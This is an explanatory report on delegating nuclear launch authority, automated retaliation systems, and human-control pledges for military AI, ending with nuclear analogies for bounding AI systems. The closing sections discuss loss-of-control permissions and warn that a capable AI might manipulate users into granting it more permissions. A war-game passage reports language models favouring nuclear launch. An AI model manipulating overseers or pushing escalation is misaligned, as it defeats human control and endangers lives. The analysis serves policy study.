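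North Korea's 2022 law does not specify how the strike would happen. "Automatically" could mean that officers have standing orders to fire if they lose contact, much like pre-delegation. It could also mean that Kim would activate a system like Perimeter, or it could be a bluff. Standing orders seem the most likely, because they need no elaborate sensors and North Korea has shown no sign of having a system like Perimeter. In 2019, Narang wrote that it would be reasonable for Kim to delegate very quickly or adopt a "dead-hand strategy".

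If officers do have such orders, they may face few other checks. Arceneaux found no evidence that North Korea uses coded locks. Lewis and Tertrais confirmed that every other nuclear state claims to require two people at some point in a launch, but they could not confirm this for North Korea. A missile unit with such orders might mistake a jammed telephone network for the attack they describe.

### Which condition best matches delegation

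| State | Main threat | Survivability of the force | Leaders and military | When the ability to launch passes down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Soviet Union, then Russia; invasion unlikely | High: a submarine always at sea | Stable, with an independent military | In peacetime |
| Pakistan | India, with much stronger conventional forces | Mobile missiles, but vulnerable communications | Army dominates; history of coups | Probably early in a crisis |
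| China | Soviet Union, then the United States; conquest unlikely | Doubtful until the late 2000s | Party controls the military | Traditionally very late |
| India | Pakistan and China; conquest unlikely | Limited, especially against China | Civilians exclude the military | Traditionally late, but earlier at sea |
| North Korea | Much stronger American and South Korean forces | Small mobile force with weak communications | One ruler who fears rivals | Probably early in a crisis |

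Delegation on land is most closely associated with having a nearby enemy with much stronger conventional forces. Pakistan and probably North Korea fit this pattern, as does Cold War France, which placed short-range nuclear weapons under its First Army to stop a Soviet advance. These states needed weapons that their troops could use before losing a conventional war. China and India had less need for such weapons, and they kept central control even when a first strike might have destroyed much of their arsenals.

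Internal threats seem to delay the delegation of launch control without preventing it. Pakistan and North Korea have good reason to distrust people with access to their weapons, so their leaders keep tight control of the weapons until war looks likely. South Africa feared for the survival of its regime but had no overwhelming enemy nearby, and it never gave its armed forces independent control.

Britain does not fit the pattern. It had the most survivable force of the five states, yet it delegated the most launch control. Survivable weapons reduce the need to launch quickly, but putting them on submarines also puts complete weapons out of the government's reach. For weapons at sea, the choice of weapon and trust in the crew seem to affect delegation more than fear of invasion does.

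These conclusions rest on very few countries, and the conditions often occur together. Pakistan has a stronger neighbour, a dominant army and battlefield missiles, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one of them. Secrecy also limits the evidence, and Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019), in *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability*, warn that outside researchers can make only modest claims about these systems. South Africa provides some of the best evidence because its programme is over and former officials have given interviews.

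Public statements may also exaggerate how differently these countries would control their nuclear weapons in a war. A weak state gains if its enemy believes that any attack could trigger a nuclear launch, so Pakistan and North Korea have a reason to overstate how readily they would delegate launch authority. China and India want to appear restrained, in keeping with their promises not to use nuclear weapons first.

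## Whether giving up control makes a nuclear threat more credible

North Korea's public promise of an automatic strike suggests that a state might give up control for a reason other than fear of being unable to retaliate. A leader who cannot stop his weapons from firing may frighten an opponent more than one who can, and so gain more from a crisis. If so, submarines that guarantee retaliation would not remove the temptation to give up control, because a state might still want the bargaining advantage.

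### Schelling and the game of chicken

The economist Thomas Schelling developed the argument in the 1950s and 1960s. A country's threat to start a nuclear war over someone else's territory is hard to believe, unlike a threat to defend its own, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. Daniel Ellsberg made much the same point in a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, published in 1968.

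In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book, Schelling compares the remedy to burning a bridge. If an army can retreat, the enemy may keep advancing in the hope that it will. Once the army has burned the bridge behind it, the enemy has to decide whether to attack troops who have no choice but to fight.

The usual illustration is the game of chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. If you visibly throw your steering wheel out of the window, you win, provided the other driver can still swerve. With some invented payoffs, in which a crash is a hundred times as bad as losing, the game looks like this:

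| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **You swerve** | 0 for both | You −1, other driver +1 |
| **You go straight** | You +1, other driver −1 | −100 for both |

Suppose the other driver thinks you will go straight with probability p. On average, going straight gives him (1 − p) − 100p and swerving gives him −p, so he should swerve if p is above 1%, even if he isn't sure that you have lost control of your car.

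With the same payoffs, a sane driver would hesitate to throw away the wheel. If the other driver fails to swerve with probability e, perhaps because he has just thrown away his own wheel, then throwing away yours is worth 1 − 101e on average, while swerving loses you at most 1. Throwing away your wheel is therefore better than certain defeat only if e is below about 2%. Your best move is to throw out a spare wheel and keep the real one, so that you look committed but can still swerve.

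Schelling found examples of such talk on both sides of the Cold War. In 1959 Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically". In October 1962 Kennedy announced that a nuclear missile fired from Cuba at any country in the Western hemisphere would require "a full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union. Schelling also thought that proposals made during the 1964 election campaign to delegate launch authority were partly meant to replace civilian hesitation with military boldness, or at least to make the enemy think so.

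But he did not recommend that the United States rely on automatic threats. He wrote that a government that must appear responsible cannot look impulsive forever, and that the Soviet Union would expect Washington to find a way to give it "one more chance".

### Three surveys about an automated threat

No state has faced a threat that it knew a machine would carry out, so the American political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz used survey experiments in Britain to test whether giving up control makes a threat more credible. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) reports three of these experiments, all preregistered, meaning that they recorded their predictions before collecting the data.

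The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin would make the final decision, while in the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence has confirmed the order, and in the automated version, the system is switched on.

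Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on 800 members of the British public in September 2023. In February 2024 they surveyed about 1,060 more, after removing the sentences about who would make the final decision because a real automated system might well include an override. In October 2024 they used the revised wording with 117 members of Parliament. Each member of the public read only one version of the threat, but MPs read both, in random order, because there were so few of them.

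| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the red line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No difference, about 39% either way |
| Support for crossing the red line | Down | Down, but not significantly | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of mistaken use if NATO does not cross it | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant difference |

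In the 2023 survey, 20% of respondents who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of the others. But 42 to 47% still supported crossing it, depending on the version.

Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to make the British public see Russia as more threatening, want more military spending and become less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. They found no significant effect on any of these in 2023, perhaps because an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, had already pushed opinion about as far as it would go. An earlier draft, *Out of the Loop* (2025), also compares the automated threat with an ambiguous one that did not openly mention nuclear use. The automated threat increased all three reactions relative to the ambiguous one. The backlash therefore seems to come mainly from openly threatening nuclear war, whether a human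 or a machine would carry out the threat.

### What the answers mean

The 2023 results are awkward for the theory, because a threat works by making it more dangerous to cross a line than to respect it. Automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points if NATO crossed the line, but it raised the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by slightly more even if NATO held back. On these averages, automation did not make holding back any safer relative to crossing.

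Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident might persuade a target to give way. That makes sense if giving way would lead Putin to switch the system off, but the scenario included no such promise. Respondents probably didn't compare the risk of giving way with the risk of resisting, and some may simply have found the system frightening.

The MPs became less willing to cross the line, even though they didn't think nuclear use was any more likely. Schelling's mechanism works by making the threat more believable, so it doesn't quite fit this result. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that voters would more easily forgive them for backing down from an unprecedented machine.

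The result could also be due to chance. Nine points is only about ten of the 117 MPs. If automation had no effect, at least one of three independent questions would still show a result this strong about 6% of the time.

A survey also cannot reproduce a crisis. The respondents had no allies pleading with them and no intelligence officers disagreeing in front of them, and nobody would die if they answered wrongly. The experiments covered only one country and one scenario, with an aggressor that had built Perimeter and had recently made nuclear threats.

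Above all, the surveys measured how a threat affects its target, so they can't show that a leader would accept the danger of making it. In the invented game of chicken, throwing away the wheel made sense only if the other driver was at least 98% likely to swerve. A leader who saw more than 40% of the British public in favour of NATO crossing the line would be taking an enormous risk by handing the decision to a computer, even though public support is not the same as the probability that NATO would cross.

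### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

*America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019), the best-known proposal for automating American retaliation, argues that new Russian and Chinese weapons leave the president too little time. This argument has little to do with bargaining. The paper cites an estimate of six minutes between a hypersonic cruise missile's launch and its impact. It also warns that stealthy cruise missiles, which fly low and take indirect routes, might destroy the command system before anyone notices them.

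They consider four responses. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, for example by putting missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack was imminent. It could station its own fast weapons near its enemies, to frighten them into arms control. Or it could build a command system based on AI. The president would choose in advance how to respond to various attacks, and the system would detect an attack, decide which response fitted and order it. This would go further than Perimeter, because the system would judge what kind of attack was under way.

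The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) described this as giving AI control of the launch button. That fairly describes the fourth option, but Lowther and McGiffin were more tentative about adopting it. They wrote that AI was "no panacea" and that a system could not learn nuclear war by repeated practice, as a computer learns the board game Go. Their main concern, they wrote, was the shrinking time available, whichever remedy the country chose.

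O'Brien answers that the new weapons change much less than claimed. Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider launched on a ballistic missile, is harder to track than an ordinary warhead but slower over a long distance, so it gives leaders more time to respond. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo could destroy a port but not an inland target such as an air base in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but the Soviet Union could already have used them during the Cold War. This answer is weaker for these six-minute missiles than for the other weapons, because an old danger can still lack a good solution.

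O'Brien's objection to the machine itself is stronger. A Go program always has the exact position of every piece, but a computer controlling nuclear weapons would depend on sensors. In a crisis an enemy would try to feed American sensors false information, and in a war it would attack the sensors and the links that carry their data. People would struggle to work out what was happening, and O'Brien sees no sign that a computer would do better. He would use AI to sort intelligence for people instead. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet ship loading at a nuclear storage site and unloading in Cuba, but its analysts did not connect them until after the missile crisis.

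O'Brien also lists cheaper ways to protect the command system, including mobile command posts, letters of last resort on submarines, and mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft. Lowther and McGiffin's own first option, a force that can absorb an attack, deals with most of the problem without automation.

### Leaders who keep a way out

The political scientist Dan Reiter argues that governments almost never bind themselves, although they should do it often if it were such a good way to win a crisis. In *Untied Hands* (2025), a summary of his book of that name, he says that leaders prefer to stay free to avoid "undesired wars", even if this makes their threats less convincing.

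Reiter (2025) reviews the evidence since 1945 in the book's *Introduction*. Every alliance treaty he examined lets members stay out of an ally's war without breaking the treaty. He found no case in which a state deliberately created a risk of accidental war to gain an advantage. Only the Cuban missile crisis partly fits the idea that fear of such a war made an opponent give way. Schelling described the 7,000 American troops in Berlin as a kind of trip wire, whose deaths would force the United States to fight, but Reiter finds that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send troops to Europe for that purpose.

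Another chapter, *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (2025), concludes that no state has given a computer the power to start a war, and that Perimeter is no exception. Reiter argues that leaders prefer to make threats convincing by "sinking costs", which means paying for something before they are challenged. A government that buys extra weapons shows it is serious but can still decide not to use them.

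He accepts that leaders may bind themselves in narrow circumstances, but as loosely as they can. Kennedy's promise of a full response in 1962 fits this. Schelling reports that Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter thought it committed Kennedy only to treat an attack on a neighbour like an attack on the United States, which left him free to choose a limited reply.

Schelling mentions a firmer commitment from Norway. Under a 1949 directive, Norwegian officers were to mobilise after an armed attack even without orders, and to treat any government order to stop as false. But Norway was promising to defend its own territory, and an invader would probably have believed that promise even without the directive.

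Pre-delegation is consistent with Reiter's argument, even though Eisenhower gave up part of his freedom to decide. Presidents kept it secret, as Soviet leaders did with Perimeter, and leaders who wanted to look bound would have publicized these arrangements. American and Soviet leaders gave up some control to make retaliation possible, but there is little sign that they did it to make their threats more credible.

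Reiter goes too far when he concludes that crises carry only "trivial" risks of unintended war, because a leader who takes no deliberate risks can still receive a false warning.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, cite Reiter's book for the logic of handing a commitment to a computer. They partly share his prediction: they expect most leaders to refuse, but worry about exceptions, such as a leader who is losing a conventional war and gambles to reverse it. They recommend survivable forces to reduce the temptation to automate, but acknowledge that this mainly helps with states that would automate for defence. A state that wanted to use automation for blackmail would still have a reason to adopt it.

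### Whether an opponent could check

In the experiments' scenario, intelligence agencies had already confirmed that the system was on. A real opponent would have to find this out, which Schwartz and Horowitz think would be extremely difficult. No state is likely to share the source code, because an enemy could search it for weaknesses. If automation brings an advantage in bargaining, a state also has a reason to claim falsely that it has automated, so that it gains the advantage without the danger. An opponent who understands this should discount the claim.

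Schwartz and Horowitz suggest several ways to make the claim more believable. A state could demonstrate the system, or its leader could stake his reputation on a public announcement. Spies or intercepted messages might support the claim. A dictator known to distrust his generals might also seem more likely to trust a machine. They add that a reasonable chance that the claim is true could be enough to make an opponent more cautious.

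A small chance may not add much, though. The MPs already put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% when Putin kept the decision himself. To make much difference, an automated system that they only half believed in would have to frighten them much more than Putin's own control did.

The hardest thing for a leader to prove is that he cannot stop a launch program once it is on. An enemy can see that an army has burned the bridge behind it and cannot quickly rebuild it, but a launch program is invisible, and its owner may be able to stop it with a single command. A successful test, like the Soviet one in 1984, would show that the equipment worked, but not whether the system was currently on or who could turn it off. Spies might learn that a leader had activated the system and still miss a hidden override.

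A prudent leader would want such an override, and an opponent who suspected one would expect him to use it. The surveys offer only limited evidence of how much this matters. When Schwartz and Horowitz stopped telling the public that a computer would make the final decision, automation no longer significantly reduced support for crossing the line. But the MPs, who read the same wording, did become less willing to cross it.

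## What nuclear states have decided about AI and the use of force

No nuclear state has announced that AI will decide when to launch, and several have promised always to leave that decision to a human. These promises have so far required them to give up little, because few officials have shown any wish to automate the decision itself. But armed forces are bringing AI into the steps before the decision, which shape what a leader believes when making it.

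### Where AI is entering nuclear command

AI could help a warning system tell a missile from a harmless object. It could merge reports from satellites, radars and spies into one picture (data fusion). It could also match weapons to targets in war plans, or set out a leader's options in a crisis. How far any state has gone with these uses is mostly secret.

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that his command would use AI to speed up human decisions and that humans would keep the authority to make them. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that nuclear uses of AI are a lower priority at the Pentagon than other uses. Some nuclear work continues, such as protecting nuclear command, control and communications from cyberattack, but the department is mainly adopting AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations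 and office work. It used AI for intelligence and planning in its recent operations in Iran.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, takes a broader view of what counts as nuclear. It argues that AI used in intelligence, cyber operations and targeting could affect how leaders detect threats, read warnings and judge an enemy's intentions.

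The two accounts are compatible, because an intelligence tool bought for conventional war can inform a nuclear decision without anyone choosing to put AI into NC3. If the two-source warning rule that Bruce Blair described still applied, a mistaken AI assessment and one faulty radar could together produce a high-confidence warning of attack.

### What governments have promised

The main Western promises about AI and nuclear weapons date from 2022. The United States made one in its Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy, and Britain made one in a defence ministry paper on AI. That year the two countries and France also submitted a joint paper to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Later commitments came from Congress, the United Nations and two meetings between American and Chinese presidents.

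| Commitment | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| American Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Policy, which a president can change |
| British defence ministry, 2022 | Human political control of British nuclear weapons at all times | Policy |
| American, British and French paper, 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Political promise |
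| American defence act, December 2024 | AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out the president's decision takes positive human action | Statute, but only a statement of policy |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, and over decisions to use the weapons | Recommendation |
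| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | By the American account, human involvement in military decisions and no autonomy for AI in major military actions | Spoken, with no agreed text |

No foreign government can check whether a state is keeping any of these promises. The American statute has no penalty for breaking it. A bill introduced in Congress in 2023 would have gone further by barring federal spending on a nuclear launch by an autonomous AI system, but that Congress did not pass it.

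The 2022 promises cover the actions that inform a decision, which should include warning and assessment. The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself, as does the most recent American restatement, which a senior defence official gave to the Washington Post in February 2026. The official said a human remained in the loop "on all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons", according to *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of the Post article. The official may have been using shorthand, but if the narrower wording becomes the standard, it will leave out the steps that inform a decision, where AI is most likely to be used.

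Scharre and Depp, who had called for China to make such a promise, describe the 2024 statement as "a valuable first step". No Chinese leader had previously agreed to the principle with an American president. Neither government said what human control would require in practice.

More than a hundred countries supported the 2025 United Nations resolution, but the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. The three Western states had already promised to keep humans in control, so they presumably objected to the resolution's other demands or to the General Assembly setting terms for their command systems.

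### The Trump-Xi talks

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. On 20 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks included the reported agreement.

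The exact scope therefore depends on Bessent's spoken words. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" stands for superintelligence, the administration's term for advanced AI. Bessent added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

This agreement covers far more than the 2024 statement, since it applies to conventional weapons too, but it requires less, because a human can be involved in a decision without making it. Bessent's sentence describes the AI system as making the decision. He also did not define a major action, so a computer that shot down an incoming missile without human approval might break the agreement or fall outside it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither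 side has explained how the agreement would work.

An unwritten understanding can still be useful if officials later turn it into procedures, but for now either government could deny having agreed to anything specific.

### Russia's position

Russia has made no comparable public promise about nuclear launch. The Philadelphia Inquirer lists the United States, Britain, France and China as states that have promised to keep a human involved. In 2024 Russia and North Korea cast the only votes against a General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russia accepts that humans should remain responsible for the use of force, but says that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise control.

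Russia's refusal to sign up is weak evidence that it plans to automate a launch. Soviet officers turned down a fully automatic trigger, and Russia was secretive about its command system long before modern AI.

Perimeter, the Russian system designed to send launch orders after the leaders are dead, would probably satisfy most of these promises, since in the usual account humans both switch it on and make the final decision. Russia could make the same pledge as the United States without changing Perimeter, so the pledge does not restrict a state very much.

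### Authority without control

The main criticism of the human-in-the-loop promise is that a person can have full authority over a decision but very little control over it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that human control means much if leaders rely on assessments written by AI, or if AI has sped up events so much that leaders need it to keep up. Paul Dean, who runs the organisation's nuclear programme, told the Washington Post that the real question was "to what extent will AI impact that human decision-making?"

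An American president may have only two or three minutes to decide whether to launch before an attack lands. That is too little time to investigate how a program reached its assessment, so he can only accept or reject it. Rejecting it would mean trusting his own instinct over a system his government has spent years building.

How much a human in the loop reduces the danger of a false alarm depends on what that person can see. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports an attack. In a hypothetical case, an officer who can compare the report with the raw sensor data might miss one such error in ten, which reduces the danger by 90 percent. An officer who sees only the program's summary might miss nine in ten, which reduces it by only 10 percent.

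Officers dismissed the American false alarm of June 1980 after noticing that the data contradicted one another. An AI system that merged the data into a single picture might have hidden the contradictions, or it might have detected them within a second and reported that a component had failed. The outcome would depend on the system's design, which a promise to keep a human in the loop does not address.

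The advice itself is another concern. The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions a recent war game at King's College London in which several leading language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, quickly favoured launching nuclear weapons. The chatbots played national leaders, so the result is weak evidence about specialised warning systems. It is more relevant to decision support, where staff under pressure might ask a general-purpose model to compare options.

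### The case that better warning buys time

Supporters of using AI in warning systems reply that it could give leaders more control. If a program cut the time officers need to assess a warning by two minutes, a president who had three minutes to decide would have five, and could use the extra time to call another leader or wait for data from a second sensor. Scharre and Depp accept that AI brings opportunities as well as risks to the nuclear chain of command.

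AI might also reduce false alarms. In the earlier example, the sensor gave one false alarm a year, and an alarm during a severe crisis had a 22% chance of being false. If AI cut the false alarm rate to one every ten years and the sensor still detected 99% of attacks, that chance would fall to about 3%.

That is a large improvement, but it could also make a leader more willing to launch, including on the false alarms that remain. In the Perimeter example, a leader with a reliable means of delayed retaliation should launch only if he is at least 95% sure of an attack. An alarm from the old sensor would make him 78% sure, so he would wait. An alarm from the better one would make him 97% sure, so he would launch, and he would be wrong about three times in a hundred.

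A leader who relies on a warning system has to know how good it is. Nobody can confirm a rate of one false alarm in ten years without watching the system for decades, and there is no real nuclear attack to test it on. A government would be relying on simulations, and it might be far more confident than the evidence justified.

The time saved by faster assessment helps only if the government uses it to deliberate. The government could instead launch sooner, or an enemy could cancel the gain with faster weapons. AI therefore improves control most in a state that can already wait before launching, because a leader under less pressure can use better warning to confirm that no attack is under way. In a state that fears losing its forces within minutes, the same system may mainly make a quick launch look safer.

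### Fail-safe reviews that cover AI

A government could find out how much control its leaders really have through a fail-safe review. This is a broad, independent check that nuclear weapons and the systems around them are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The review led by Jeane Kirkpatrick in the early 1990s helped bring coded control to American submarines. The latest American review ended in 2024, before the armed forces had much experience with AI models that can act on their own.

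The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to conduct reviews that cover AI. It argues that three assumptions behind earlier reviews may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can adequately test the technology. It also says that the people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials don't understand the models. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states have to turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

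A useful review would have to cover information as well as orders. Reviewers could trace every AI-produced assessment that might reach a president in a crisis and check whether officers can still see the data behind it. They could run exercises in which the AI is wrong and count how often the staff notice. They could test whether the staff can still run the command system with the AI switched off.

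States could conduct these reviews without a treaty and without showing their findings to an enemy. Reviews are therefore more practical than verified limits, but they give a rival little reassurance. They can also go out of date quickly, because an armed force may replace an AI model every few months with one that behaves differently, whereas a coded lock may stay in a bomb for decades.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

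In 2026 the American government publicly fought Anthropic, one of its own suppliers, over limits on military AI. The fullest account of how the dispute began is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

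In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, explained his objection in a podcast that The Republic reported on in March 2026. He said he had asked Anthropic to imagine a Chinese hypersonic missile that left the United States 90 seconds to respond, and then a swarm of drones, and that the company offered an exception each time. Michael replied that exceptions would not work because he could not predict every use of AI over the next twenty years. He wanted a partner "who's not going to wig out in the middle", and he wanted more autonomous weapons because rivals such as China could build them too.

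Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also said that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

The two sides disagree about what Amodei said when Michael raised the missile attack. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the administration, Amodei told the Pentagon it should check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said every draft of the contract had allowed missile defence. Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the department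 would have to call in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. He refused, and Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments that depended on them up to six months. Hegseth formally applied the label in March.

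### Two court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for the company. The law in that case covers an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, and the judge found that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, but she accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

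On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the second law is broader and covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that a company's good intentions make no difference under this law. The dissenting judge thought the law was aimed at deception and should not apply to a supplier that openly enforces its own terms.

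The appeals ruling leaves that label in place. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request. The department has replaced Claude with other models, according to a BBC report published by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

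### Whether the dispute was about tools that must always work

Much of the department's case sounds like the "always" side of the always/never dilemma. In the memorandum that justified the label, Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, Thayer (2026) likewise argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain whether a vital tool will be available. Anthropic made a "never" argument about autonomous weapons because it feared that an unreliable system would kill people by mistake.

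The evidence that Anthropic could suddenly shut down its model was poor. The California court found it undisputed that once the department had a model, Anthropic could not access it, alter it, switch it off or see the department's prompts. By then the government had backed away from the claim that the company had a back door. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

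Anthropic's limits were also purely contractual. The terms would not have stopped Claude from working if an officer had used it for a prohibited purpose. The limits depended on people choosing to obey them, which made them more like Eisenhower's written instructions than a permissive action link.

The appeals court relied on a more serious version of the worry, that a future model could refuse an order the old one would have carried out. Armed forces need new models, and Anthropic shapes each model's behavior during training. The majority wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This had already happened in a small way in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the California court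 found no sign that the agency suspected malice. The department also tests each new model before using it, which should catch common refusals but might miss rare ones.

Reliability was therefore part of the dispute, but it probably doesn't explain the department's refusal to compromise. Officials said they had no interest in the two prohibited uses, and the day after Hegseth signed the label, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Officials complained most consistently about who would set the limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, and a Pentagon spokesman said no company would dictate how the department made operational decisions.

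Competition made it easier for the department to refuse Anthropic's limits. Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted "all lawful use", so the department could replace Claude within months, even though it had discovered how much it depended on the model. One company could not bind the government for long while its rivals offered similar models without the same limits.

The dispute is weaker evidence about whether the United States would accept limits it wrote itself and could lift in an emergency. Throughout, the Pentagon kept its own policy that a human must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Pakistan drew a similar distinction when it refused American locks and then developed its own.

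## What carries over from nuclear weapons to bounded AI

Engineers have to build the limits on a military AI system, whoever sets them, and nuclear command and control suggests three ways to do so. A permissive action link (PAL) resembles an authorisation that an AI system needs before it can act. Pre-delegation resembles a standing mandate to act alone under stated conditions. Perimeter resembles an agent that gains authority when its overseers fall silent. In each case, designers have to decide what the system should do when it loses contact with the people in charge.

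| Nuclear device | AI counterpart | What happens on lost contact | Where the match is weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Authorisation before each important action | The system does nothing | A warhead cannot look for a way round its lock |
| Pre-delegation | Standing mandate for stated conditions | The system acts if it judges that the conditions hold | A president can question a general and dismiss him |
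| Perimeter | Agent that gains authority when its overseers fall silent | Silence helps to unlock action | Perimeter passed authority to people, by most accounts |

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of these comparisons point out that AI is general-purpose software, that private companies lead its development, and that it changes fast and is hard to inspect. Hatz replies that even a failed comparison can be useful, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is true, but almost any comparison meets this standard, so each parallel needs a stricter test.

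### An authorisation in place of a code

AI engineers already use something like a PAL. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes what a system can technically reach from its permissions, the actions it is authorized to take. For example, a system might be able to read posts on a social media site but have no permission to publish any. The playbook recommends giving a system only the permissions its task requires.

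*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) proposes a way to find the minimum permissions an AI needs for a task. Testers describe a realistic task with one correct course of action and several wrong ones. They work out which permissions each course requires and withhold those that only the wrong ones require.

This method can block only the mistakes that the testers thought of. It also fails when the right and wrong actions need the same permission, such as firing at an enemy and firing at a friend. PALs have the same limitation, since the correct code unlocks the weapon whether the order is justified or mistaken.

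The match is weaker for the people who hold the codes. The playbook warns that a highly capable AI system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more permissions. The designers of PALs worried about thieves, allied pilots and their own troops, but they didn't have to guard against the weapon itself manipulating an officer into giving it the code.

Some researchers have discussed "Permissive Action Links for AI" that rival states might share. Hatz cites a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding, which found that sharing complex nuclear safety technology requires close cooperation and much trust, because each side risks exposing secrets. Pakistan's refusal of American PALs suggests that a state would be at least as suspicious of a foreign lock on its AI.

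### Standing mandates and cyber defence

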